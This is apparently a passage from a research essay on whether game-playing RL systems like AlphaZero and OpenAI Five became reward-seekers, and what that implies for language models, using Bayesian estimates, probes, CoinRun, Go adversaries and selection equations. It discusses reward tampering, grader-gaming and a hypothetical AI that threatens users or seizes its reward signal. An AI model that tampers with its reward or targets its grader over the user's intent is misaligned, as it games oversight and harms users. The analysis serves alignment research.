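AlphaZero's search does not make premise 4 false under the definition used here. But someone who counts any explicit search over results as pursuing reward would have to reject the premise for AlphaZero. OpenAI Five or AlphaStar could still support the modest version of the argument, but the bolder version would lose its best example, AlphaZero, the only one of the three systems whose reward closely matched winning.

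### Planning and tampering are separate questions

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, separates two questions that are easy to confuse in a comment on *Physics of RL*, an essay about when training produces reward-seeking. One is whether an AI plans ahead. The other is whether it treats the reward process as part of the world, and so as something it could change, or as fixed. Any combination is possible. Byrnes's examples involve an AI that earns reward based on a user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The table adds cases from games:

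| | Treats the reward process as fixed | Treats the reward process as part of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | The AI plans how to force the user to exercise forever. *In games:* AlphaZero | The AI plans to take control of its reward signal and set it as high as possible. *In games:* the tree-search agents that headed for a tile with an enormous reward |
| **Does not plan ahead** | The AI happens to pressure the user, gets more reward, and gradually learns to make threats. *In games:* OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and the CoastRunners boat | The AI happens to tamper with its reward, and training reinforces this until it does so reliably. *In games:* REALab's standard agent, which pushed the blocks that stored its reward |

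The division shows why AlphaZero's planning doesn't by itself make it likely to tamper. It also shows that treating the reward process as fixed doesn't make an AI safe. The exercise-obsessed AI never touches its reward signal but is still dangerous, because its reward doesn't match what the user wanted. AlphaZero's planning is harmless partly because its reward matches the task and partly because it can only make chess moves.

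Byrnes's two questions don't fully identify reward-seekers, however. A language model could work out what its grader rewards and produce exactly that, without considering whether it could change the grader. Like AlphaZero, it would plan ahead and treat the reward process as fixed, yet it would be a reward-seeker. It differs from AlphaZero because it infers its standard of success from beliefs about the grader, and would change its behavior if those beliefs changed. AlphaZero's engineers wrote the standard into its simulator, and its search has no beliefs about a grader.

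## What the absence of visible reward-seeking can show

The main evidence for premise 4 is how the three systems played. They won, and nobody reported that they pursued anything besides winning. But an agent that wanted reward could have played the same way, so the strength of this evidence depends on how likely such an agent was to reveal that it wanted reward.

### Why the two goals lead to the same moves

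Two Go programs of equal skill could have different goals. The first program's goal is to win. The second has a model of the code that records results, and its goal is for that code to record +1. In any position, the first picks the move with the highest probability p of winning. The second picks the move with the highest expected reward, which is 2p − 1 when a win is recorded as +1 and a loss as −1. The same move maximizes both, so the programs play identically, even in positions that neither has seen before. Watching more games therefore wouldn't show which program has which goal.

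In chess, a program that seeks reward would make the same choices as one that wants the best score under tournament rules, even when draws are possible. Suppose a safe move always leads to a draw, while a risky one wins 40% of the time and loses 60%. If the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the risky move has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so both programs take the draw. A program that cared only about its number of wins would take the risk, so draws can distinguish that goal from reward-seeking.

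After training ended, AlphaZero gained no reward by beating Stockfish, and OpenAI Five gained none by beating OG. A reward-seeker that understood this would have had no reason to win. But the networks received the same kinds of input in these games as in training, so a reward-seeker would have had no way to tell that the rewards had stopped.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models. Its test for telling the two goals apart changes a model's beliefs by training it on documents, so it can't be used on a chess network, which can't process text.

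### How far a clean record should move a prior

Bayes' rule shows how little such a record can settle. Let S mean that a system is a reward-seeker and N that observers see no sign of it. Then

P(S | N) = P(S) · P(N | S) / [P(S) · P(N | S) + P(not S) · P(N | not S)].

Suppose someone starts with a 10% *prior*, meaning the probability they give to S before looking at the record. They think a reward-seeker would show nothing 98% of the time, because it would give itself away only if it came across a rare situation, such as a bug in the scoring code. For simplicity, assume that other systems never produce a false alarm. The probability after seeing nothing is

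0.1 × 0.98 / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.098 / 0.998 ≈ 9.8%.

The record has barely changed anything. Now suppose researchers run a test that a reward-seeker passes unnoticed only 20% of the time. A clean result then gives

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%.

Having three systems instead of one adds little evidence. If someone gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that this kind of training makes all three reward-seekers, and each reward-seeker would independently show no sign of it 98% of the time, then seeing no sign in any of the three lowers that probability only to about 9.5%.

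The same record can be strong evidence against goals that conflict with winning. For example, if OpenAI Five had valued gold for its own sake and sacrificed matches to collect more, it would probably not have won 99.4% of its public games. If such an agent were only a twentieth as likely to achieve that record as one that wanted to win, a 10% prior on this hypothesis would fall to about 0.6%. Reward-seeking is hard to rule out because an agent that seeks a well-matched reward doesn't lose any games by doing so.

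### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers can also look inside a trained network. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched for human chess concepts in the network's activations, its internal numbers. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops. Others, such as king safety and threats, came from the formula Stockfish uses to evaluate a position.

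The researchers drew positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the network's 16,384 activations at each of its 20 layers. For every concept and layer, they trained a *probe*, a simple formula for estimating the concept from a small share of the activations. They then measured its accuracy on new positions with r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers.

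Early in training, probes had difficulty predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation, but after 64,000 updates a probe at the tenth layer reached an r² above 0.75. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy was higher in later layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead even without its tree search.

Both of the imaginary programs from earlier would need these concepts, since a player that wants reward must protect its king as carefully as one that wants to win. We can't tell the two programs apart by the network's forecast of the result either, because in AlphaZero the expected result and the expected reward are the same number, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. This method also couldn't find a representation of the reward process, because the training code records a win the same way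 whatever the position, which leaves nothing for a probe to predict.

McGrath and colleagues also caution that a successful probe shows only a correlation. The network might compute something that usually accompanies king safety, or compute king safety without using it to choose moves. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a follow-up, extracted new concepts from AlphaZero instead of starting from a list of human ones, and four leading grandmasters then studied these concepts through puzzles. This search was broader, but it still used chess positions to find ideas about chess.

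### What OpenAI Five's memory predicted

OpenAI Five has no built-in search, but its network carries a memory, or *hidden state*, from one step to the next. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) tested whether that memory contained information about later events, such as which building a hero would attack.

They trained small additional networks, called decoders, to predict these events from the hidden state alone. The target for a decoder is 1 just before the event and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/900 for each step further back. With 7.5 steps a second, an attack 60 seconds away has a target of

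(1 − 1/900)⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61,

while an event that is very distant or never happens has a target near 0. A decoder therefore predicts both whether an event will happen and roughly how soon.

In 1,000 games of self-play, decoders trained on later versions of the agent could predict events further ahead. Raiman and colleagues report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds in advance. In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower inside the enemy base, then stopped predicting it when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

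These results are good evidence that the network tracks where a match is heading, but weaker evidence that it plans. The decoders also predicted which of the team's own buildings the enemy would destroy, which the agent was certainly not planning. A hidden state that merely recorded where the heroes were going might allow some of the same predictions. Raiman and colleagues only read the network's memory. To show that the agent was using a plan, researchers could change the part of the memory that indicates one tower and see whether the team attacked another.

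Some decoders predicted reward itself, including future gold and the rewards and penalties for kills and deaths. This is closer to the subject of premise 4, but gold and deaths are also parts of the game that any good player must anticipate. In one sequence, a decoder predicted that a hero would die, and the prediction faded as the hero escaped. A network with the goal of winning would need to anticipate its deaths whether or not it represented the fact that the training code deducted a point for each one.

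### When the coin moved

Goals that produce the same behavior during training can produce different behavior when the environment changes. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

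*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that an agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so nearly all of the first agent's successes could have happened by accident as it moved right.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent's value network forecast the most reward when the agent was next to the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to its forecasts. But the policy took the agent straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value network and the policy had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

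Pursuing these substitutes had never lowered the agents' reward in training, because the coin was always beside the wall. When 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents ignored the coin much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

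One could call the CoinRun agent's running right a goal or a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose a test in which a policy counts as goal-directed if its path is more probable under a mix of agents pursuing various rewards than under a mix of arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, a policy that traveled efficiently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, but the CoinRun agent resembles the first policy because it still dodged obstacles skillfully.

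CoinRun gives premise 4 some support. The reward was correct throughout training, yet the agent learned to run right instead of pursuing whatever earned reward. An agent that understood that coins earned points would have turned back for them. The support is limited because a reward-seeker that mistakenly believed the end of the level earned points would also have run right. It could not have discovered the mistake, because reward was not among its inputs.

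Identifying a goal inside a network takes much more work. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had learned to find cheese in the top-right part of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Predictions based on three distances in the maze, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

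About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels (grids of activations that correspond to places in the maze) that tracked the cheese's location. When they replaced these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's preferred move changed 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Increasing a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the agent to a place they had chosen.

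The researchers changed the supposed goal and the behavior followed, which is stronger evidence than a probe provides. But they also found signs of other cheese-tracking mechanisms that they had not located, even though the network has only 3.5 million parameters. A comparable test for reward-seeking in AlphaZero would require finding a representation of the result record, which may not exist.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

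Opponents can also create unfamiliar situations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo, an open-source program trained much like AlphaZero. One adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which already makes it far stronger than humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

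AlphaZero seems to have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite a separate study in which an adversary won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero running 800 simulations a move.

KataGo's forecasts suggest that it lost through error, rather than out of habit or because it had another goal. For most of a losing game, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often reversed this only one move before the capture. A program that valued rings of stones more than victory could have kept building them while correctly predicting defeat. KataGo also lost less often when it looked further ahead, as one would expect if it had misjudged the position. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, suggests that the attacks delay the loss until it is too far ahead for the network to foresee.

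Another attack seems to exploit something more like a habit. It tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules being used. The opponent then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo lost. Passing early presumably caused no problems in self-play against a similar opponent.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues had limited success in fixing the ring weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). After KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, the original adversary never won. Tseng and colleagues retrained that adversary with 8% of the compute used for the defense, and it won 92% of the time. They also put a second program through nine rounds of attack and defense, but a new version of the attack still beat it in 90% of games. A third program, built on a different type of neural network, also lost to ring attacks. The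 researchers suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an opponent that reasons in the same way never exposes the shared mistake.

A reward-seeker would have wanted to avoid these losses as much as a program that wanted to win, so they are not evidence for or against premise 4. They do show that a serious flaw can go unnoticed in ordinary play. KataGo came out in 2019, and players, including professionals, used it heavily for years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses until an adversary trained for the purpose found them. A motive that doesn't cause the program to lose games can go unnoticed more easily.

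### Networks with no concept of reward

A defender of premise 4 can reply that 10% is far too high a prior. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses *situational awareness* to mean a model's understanding that it is a model in training, what the training will reward, and what the world is basically like. Reward-seeking as defined here requires at least part of this, some representation of the process that gives the reward, and the game networks had almost nothing to build one from.

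AlphaZero's entire input for chess is a stack of 8×8 grids showing the last eight positions, whose turn it is, which castling moves remain, how many times a position has occurred, and how many moves the players have made. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar received far richer observations of their games. AlphaStar's human data consisted of StarCraft games, not text about machine learning. None of the three networks received its reward or a description of its training as input.

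Training also did not favor forming a concept of the reward process in these systems. A representation is useful to a network if it helps predict something that varies or choose between actions. The reward process in chess was the same in every game, and no move could change it, so modeling it would not have improved any decision.

The failures in Go support this reply. Tseng and colleagues write that even the defended programs don't properly represent rings of stones, which amateurs learn to recognize easily, despite many training examples in which rings decided the game. Networks that struggle to form such a useful concept seem unlikely to form one that wouldn't help them win.

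Redwood Research's argument that reward-seeking is a simple goal is weak for game-playing networks, because a goal's simplicity depends on the concepts a network already has. A chess network can represent winning much more easily than a training process it has never observed.

An agent can sometimes learn to recognize what earns reward. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a DeepMind agent that played many games. The agent never received the reward as an input, so it had to infer from its observations whether it was in a rewarding situation. But it could do this by comparing the simulated world with the goal of the current game, so it didn't need to represent the code that calculated the reward.

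Multiplying two guesses gives one estimate of the prior. If a game network has a 1% chance of forming any concept of its reward process, and a 10% chance of pursuing reward if it does, the prior is 0.1%. The table applies the two earlier calculations to this and other priors.

| Prior probability of reward-seeking | After a record that a reward-seeker would match 98% of the time | After a test that a reward-seeker would pass 20% of the time |
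|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 0.98% | 0.20% |
| 0.1% | 0.098% | 0.020% |

Lowering the prior from 10% to 0.1% makes reward-seeking a hundred times less likely before anyone looks at the games. The record of play then reduces the probability by only a fiftieth. The 1% is a guess, but any figure near it leads to the same conclusion that premise 4 is very probably true, and that nearly all of the reason for believing it comes from what the networks could observe and learn.

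This makes the premise easier to defend but weakens the argument. If the game systems did not seek reward because they had no concept of a reward process, they probably would not have sought it with a badly matched reward either. The CoastRunners boat had such a reward, and nothing suggests that it became a reward-seeker. The good match and the closed reward channel may therefore have contributed little to the absence of reward-seeking, which the argument uses them to explain.

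## When training favors reward-seeking, and why a single game may not

To judge which features of the games explain the absence of reward-seeking, we need to know when training strengthens one way of thinking at the expense of another.

The simplest such account is the *behavioral selection model*. It treats a trained network as a mixture of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations in the network that influence its actions. In a chess network, one pattern might be "if a knight attacks the queen, move the queen." A reward-seeking pattern would be "work out what the scoring code counts as a win, and do that." Training affects these patterns only through the actions they lead to. When an action earns more reward than usual, the update strengthens whatever computations produced it. As *Physics of RL* puts it, a pattern that correlates with high reward becomes more common during reinforcement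 learning.

Training can't reinforce a pattern the network never forms, even one that would earn a lot of reward. Which patterns form depends on the network's design, its starting parameters and anything it learned earlier. The behavioral selection model treats these influences as a prior, and selection then shifts the balance among the patterns that exist.

### From one in a million to one half

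Suppose a model uses reward-seeking thought in some training episodes and not in others. Let p be the share of episodes in which it does, a the average reward in those episodes, and b the average reward in the rest. The *reward advantage* of reward-seeking is g = a − b.

Over a short stretch of training dt, let the update multiply the weight of each kind of episode by 1 + (its average reward) × dt, then rescale the weights so that the shares add up to 1. The average reward over all episodes is pa + (1 − p)b. Reward-seeking episodes beat this average by (1 − p)g, so their share changes at the rate

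dp/dt = g p(1 − p).

This is easier to solve in terms of the log-odds, L = ln[p/(1 − p)], which are 0 when p is one half and negative when p is smaller. Since dL/dp = 1/[p(1 − p)], the factors of p cancel, which leaves

dL/dt = g, and therefore L(t) = L(0) + gt.

If reward-seeking starts out in one episode in a million, L(0) is about −13.8, so its share of episodes reaches one half when gt = 13.8. That takes 138 units of training with an advantage of 0.1 and 13,800 with an advantage of 0.001.

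Here t is the total amount of updating, which represents optimization intensity in this model. It affects the outcome only through the product gt. More training therefore makes reward-seeking more common only if g is positive, meaning that reward-seeking already has an advantage. If g is zero, training doesn't change p, and if g is negative, more training makes reward-seeking rarer.

### AlphaZero's two zeros

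For AlphaZero, g was probably zero or very close to it. A program that aims to win and one that aims to have the code record a win choose the same moves and earn the same reward, so training favors neither. The share p was probably zero as well, because the network had almost nothing from which to form a concept of its reward process. If either g or p is zero, dp/dt stays at zero, and training for 700 million updates instead of 700,000 would not change that.

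Luck can still move p when g is zero. The few games that involve reward-seeking thought might happen to end in wins, and training would then strengthen the pattern. But if lucky gains and unlucky losses cancel on average, and p starts at one in a million, its chance of ever reaching one half is at most two in a million. A higher chance would raise the average value of p above one in a million.

The equation describes AlphaZero only roughly. It assumes that reward directly strengthens the thinking behind a game, but AlphaZero's network learns its moves by copying the search, and the game's result mainly trains its predictions of who will win. The equation also assumes that each episode uses one of two distinct ways of thinking, which is easier to picture in a language model that writes out its reasoning than in a network that evaluates a chess position.

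The figure of 13.8 also depends on the form of the update, and for a rare pattern it may be a large underestimate. Suppose training adjusts L in the direction that increases average reward, at a speed proportional to the slope. Then dL/dt = g p(1 − p), and raising p from one in a million to one half takes gt of about a million. Progress is slow because so few episodes contain the pattern at first. With 512 episodes per batch, it would appear about once every 2,000 batches.

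### An advantage without a flawed reward

Premises 2 and 3, the matched reward and the closed channel, matter in this model because they limit g. An agent that can overwrite its score may earn far more by thinking about the score than by doing its task. If it can't overwrite the score and the reward matches the task, a reward-seeker can't earn more than an agent that already does the task as well as possible.

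But agents in training don't yet do the task as well as possible, and reward-seeking might help them improve. Suppose a language model has to write a program from a vague request, and hidden tests check exactly what the user wants. If the model starts coding immediately, it passes 50% of the time. If it first considers what the tests are likely to check, it notices requirements it would have missed and passes 60% of the time. So g is 0.1, even though the reward matches the task and the model can't touch the tests.

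The size of reward-seeking's advantage depends on the alternative. If thinking about what the *user* wants also led to a 60% pass rate, reward-seeking would have an advantage over careless coding but not over thinking about the user. In chess, thinking about the scoring code has no such advantage, because the goal is the same in every game.

The two conditions rule out only the advantages that reward-seeking gets from exploiting a mismatch or altering the reward process. Reward-seeking could still have other advantages, so the conditions don't support the bolder version of the argument, which needs them to prevent reward-seeking in general.

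### Traits that spread by association

A formula from evolutionary biology describes selection more generally. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models that are undergoing reinforcement learning. Let s be how strongly an output shows some trait, T the average of s over all outputs, and ω an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If Δs is any change in the trait score of the same output, then

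ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

This is the *Price equation*. To derive it, we subtract the old average, E[s], from the new average, E[ω(s + Δs)], which gives E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]. Because ω averages 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of ω and s.

The covariance, or *selection* term, is positive when training makes outputs with the trait more probable. The earlier equation is the special case where s is 1 for reward-seeking episodes and 0 for the rest, and ω is 1 + (an episode's reward minus the average reward)dt. The covariance is then g p(1 − p)dt.

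A trait can have a positive covariance with reward without causing high reward, as long as it accompanies something that does. Soubki and colleagues call this *hitchhiking*, and they first simulated it with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on an answer's quality, not on the trait. The trait still became more common when it tended to accompany good answers, and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. If no answer showed the trait, its frequency could not change, which matches the case p = 0.

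They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Depending on the run, the suggestion was right for 10% to 90% of the training questions. Each run had 100 updates, each using 16 new questions and eight responses per question.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. This change closely matched the Price equation. With four options to choose from, a model that struggles with arithmetic could earn more reward by trusting a hint that is right half the time than by guessing.

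In these runs the reward matched the task on the training questions, and the model couldn't alter it. Training still strengthened the model's habit of following hints, which the researchers didn't want. This habit isn't reward-seeking, but it is a reason not to assume that a correct reward controls everything else that training strengthens.

The second part of the Price equation, the *transmission* term, measures how an update changes the trait score of a given output. This term is zero for a trait visible in the text, because a flattering answer is flattering no matter which version of the model wrote it. It may not be zero for an internal trait, because the same chess move could come from a goal of winning before an update and from a goal of earning reward afterward.

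This qualifies the claim that training can't change p when g is zero, because that claim covers only selection. An update could in principle change the reasons behind AlphaZero's moves without making any move more or less likely. The equation gives no reason to expect such changes to favor reward-seeking, but it doesn't rule them out. When Soubki and colleagues tested internal traits, they avoided this problem by training only the layers after the one where they measured the trait.

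### A race between two skills

The simple equation treats the advantage as constant, but an agent improves as it trains. *Physics of RL*, a blog post from early 2026, lets both ways of thinking improve. In each environment, the agent's expected reward is

J = p·s_R + (1 − p)·s_L,

where p is again the share of episodes with reward-seeking thought. The *reward-seeking skill* s_R is the average reward in those episodes, and the *local skill* s_L is the average reward in the rest. The post calls the second skill local because it consists of habits that help in one environment but may not help elsewhere. The difference s_R − s_L is the *skill gap*, which is the reward advantage g under another name.

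Both skills can eventually reach the same maximum, so perfect performance never requires reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* notes that, in the extreme, an agent could memorize a good action for every situation in training without any concept of reward. Each skill also improves faster the more often the agent uses it, so a skill that gets ahead early gets more practice and may pull further ahead.

According to the post, reward-seeking can win in a single environment in two ways. It can start with higher skill, as long as the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or it can start level and improve fast enough to overtake the local skill. A commenter suggests that thinking explicitly about reward might help an AI discover good strategies and so learn faster, but adds that a task-specific motive might make good strategies easier to notice.

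In the simple equation, how common reward-seeking becomes depends on how fast the local skill catches up. Suppose reward-seeking starts with an advantage of 0.3, and the local skill closes the gap so that 0.3·e^(−t/20) remains after t units of training. Over an endless run, the advantage adds up to 0.3 × 20 = 6. If reward-seeking starts in one in a million episodes, its log-odds rise from −13.8 to −7.8, and it levels off at about one episode in 2,500. If the local skill takes three times as long to catch up, the total is 18, and reward-seeking ends up in more than 98% of episodes.

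In both cases, training has almost no further effect once the gap has closed. Even if reward-seeking were temporarily useful to a game agent, heavy training afterward would not keep making it more common.

#### Many environments

The outcome can change when an agent learns many tasks at once. In *Physics of RL*, an agent that thinks about the grader more often in one environment may also do so more often in others, and either skill may carry over too. The post predicts more transfer between similar environments.

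Suppose the agent trains to completion in n environments like the one above, and that reward-seeking thought transfers fully between them while local skills don't transfer at all. Each environment then adds 6 to the same log-odds of reward-seeking, for a total of 6n. One environment leaves reward-seeking rare, but three add 18, which is more than the 13.8 needed to reach one half. If only a tenth of each environment's effect transfers to each of the others, reaching one half takes 15 environments.

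*Physics of RL* calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins out the *critical diversity*. In its simulations, this number is higher when reward-seeking starts out rarer, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Making reward-seeking a thousand times rarer at the start therefore multiplies the required number of environments by a roughly constant factor, whereas in the simplified sum above it would add only about one environment.

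The post also simulated environments that differ from one another. Each had a position in an abstract space, and what the agent learned in one environment carried over more to closer ones. The number of environments ranged from one to 10,000. The lines had similar slopes whether the space had four dimensions or 100. The actual numbers of environments mean little, because the post rescaled each space to make the results comparable.

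The prediction holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. Variety alone isn't enough, because if the advantage is zero in every environment, as it seems to be in chess, the total across a hundred environments is also zero.

The post describes its assumptions as strong and unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task through local habits doesn't make the reward-seeking approach any better at it. But an agent that thinks about its grader still has to do the arithmetic or write the code, so it would probably benefit from those habits. According to the post, including this effect would make training more likely to favor reward-seeking.

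### Measuring what training favors

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. Researchers from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

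Apollo Research presents measurement as a way to compare and test the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about training. *Physics of RL* had already suggested checking whether quantities like skill gaps and transfer describe real training before making the mathematics more elaborate.

### More variety on the same budget

In the earlier calculation for many environments, each new environment added training. A developer might instead divide the same amount of training among more tasks.

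Take the same example again, but with a fixed budget of 60 units of training divided equally among n environments. The initial advantage is still 0.3, reward-seeking thought still transfers fully, and each local skill still closes its gap as before. If local skills don't transfer, the log-odds rise by

6n(1 − e^(−3/n)).

If local skills transfer fully, the agent improves in every environment at once, so training on many environments is like training on one. The table shows the final share of episodes with reward-seeking thought, given an initial share of one in a million.

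| Number of environments | Local skills don't transfer | Local skills transfer fully |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 85% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.03% |

In the middle column, every row has the same budget, so each local skill gets less practice as the number of environments grows. Reward-seeking therefore keeps its initial advantage for longer, and practice in every environment strengthens it. AlphaZero's training was at the opposite extreme, since each network spent its whole budget on one game.

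As the right-hand column shows, variety makes no difference in this example if ordinary skills transfer between tasks as easily as reward-seeking does.

### Why variety might not be enough

That last possibility is realistic for language models. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gives arithmetic as an example of a skill that probably generalizes well but isn't reward-seeking. Reading instructions carefully and checking one's work are also useful in many environments. Training on varied tasks could strengthen these skills, and thinking about the grader might then earn little extra reward.

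Reward-seeking thought also has drawbacks, which the model leaves out. Suppose it raises a language model's success rate from 60% to 62% but takes 300 extra tokens, and the training process subtracts 0.01 from the reward for every 100 tokens. The gain is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.03, so g is −0.01. After 1,000 units of training, the odds of reward-seeking would be about 22,000 times lower. In a network of fixed size like AlphaZero's, any part that modeled the reward process would be unavailable for chess.

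Another comment on the post points out that reward-seeking could make an agent either less or more efficient. If it only adds a layer on top of the skills that each task needs anyway, the agent would do better to improve those skills. If it replaces many separate habits with one general method, it could be the more efficient option. Which is closer to the truth probably depends on the tasks. Thinking about the grader can't replace knowing how to prove a theorem, but it might help a model decide how much detail to include in the proof.

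Varied training may also produce something other than a single general motive. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* describes three possible results of training that alternates between objectives: a generalist, a policy that behaves differently in different environments, or repeated switching between strategies. The outcome depends on how easily the agent can tell the environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to use the same circuitry for all of them. An agent that always knows which task it faces could learn a separate set of habits for each.

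If training produces a general motive, it need not be reward-seeking. Redwood Research argues that the reasons for expecting reward-seeking also apply to a wider family of motives aimed at whatever makes training or developers keep an AI's current behavior. It calls these motives *fitness-seeking*, and reward is only one candidate for their target. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes the *Physics of RL* framework with any number of motivations competing in each kind of task, where reinforcing one weakens the others. The two-way split in the equations does not show this competition. For example, a pattern that beats careless habits by 0.1 could still lose to a sincere wish to help the user.

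#### The starting point

How common a pattern is when training begins can matter as much as its advantage. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer process. In the simple equation, too, reward-seeking grows by about a millionth of g per unit of training when its share is one in a million, but by 0.09g, or 90,000 times as fast, when its share is 10%.

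The sharpest difference between the games and language models is that AlphaZero and OpenAI Five started from random parameters, while a language model has already been trained on other data before reinforcement learning begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on a language model can work largely by selecting among strategies already in that earlier data, and that improving those strategies sometimes plays a smaller part. Reinforcement learning can also teach the model to use different strategies for different problems. Since the earlier data can include text about graders, reward-seeking may be one of the strategies it can select.

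Reward can strengthen a strategy only if the model uses it during training, even if it is already available to the model. As *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* explains, exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates. This could protect a language model from learning to seek reward for a while, but less reliably than AlphaZero's complete lack of information about its training. If a language model mentions its grader in even one successful answer, training has something to reinforce.

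### Four explanations for the same record

Any of several features of the games could explain why reward-seeking didn't appear. The table lists four, along with what each would imply for a language model that also has a matched reward and a closed channel.

| Possible explanation | Role in the simple equation | Would it still protect the language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking gave no advantage | g was zero | Not if thinking about the grader helps with unclear tasks |
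| The network had no concept of a reward process | p was zero | Probably not, since the model may have learned the concept from text |
| Each network learned a single game | No other environments could add to the log-odds | Not if its training covers many kinds of task |
| No action could alter the reward process | g could not grow large through tampering | Yes, as long as the channel stays closed |

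All three systems had all four features, though the first is somewhat uncertain. An agent that understood how OpenAI Five's shaped reward worked might have had a small advantage. But the reward's weights were the same in every match, so the agent could learn by trial and error what earned reward. It therefore had no obvious need to think about the scoring code, even though the reward didn't perfectly match winning.

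Each explanation predicts the same clean record, so the record can't change their relative odds. Someone who thinks a missing concept is twice as likely as a closed channel to be the main cause should still think so after studying all three systems. The explanations are also compatible, and either of the first two would have been enough on its own. Removing one protection might therefore not change how a game agent behaves, but a language model could lose several at once.

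According to the argument, the match and the closed channel prevent reward-seeking. The closed channel appears directly in the table, and the match contributes to the first row by removing any gain from exploiting a flawed reward. The other two features are unrelated to the quality of the reward. If they were the main reason AlphaZero avoided reward-seeking, a developer could copy its clean reward exactly and still not avoid it.

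Comparing finished language models is a poor way to separate the explanations. Later versions of o3 sided more with what they believed the grader wanted, while *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3. But the two models differ in too many ways to show which difference caused the contrasting results. *Physics of RL* considers it hopelessly difficult to test its assumptions on existing training runs and recommends small experiments instead.

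Researchers would start with tasks where thinking about the grader helps a language model, and train the model on examples of such reasoning so that it sometimes occurs. They would then run reinforcement learning on each task separately to see whether a larger skill gap makes the reasoning spread faster, and measure how much of it appears on tasks outside training. Finally, they would train on larger and larger sets of tasks. If the prediction about variety is right, reward-seeking should take over with fewer initial examples when the set is larger.

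Researchers can vary the training history on this scale, at least with simpler agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compared more than 100 training sequences of one or more tasks and tested the resulting behavior in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

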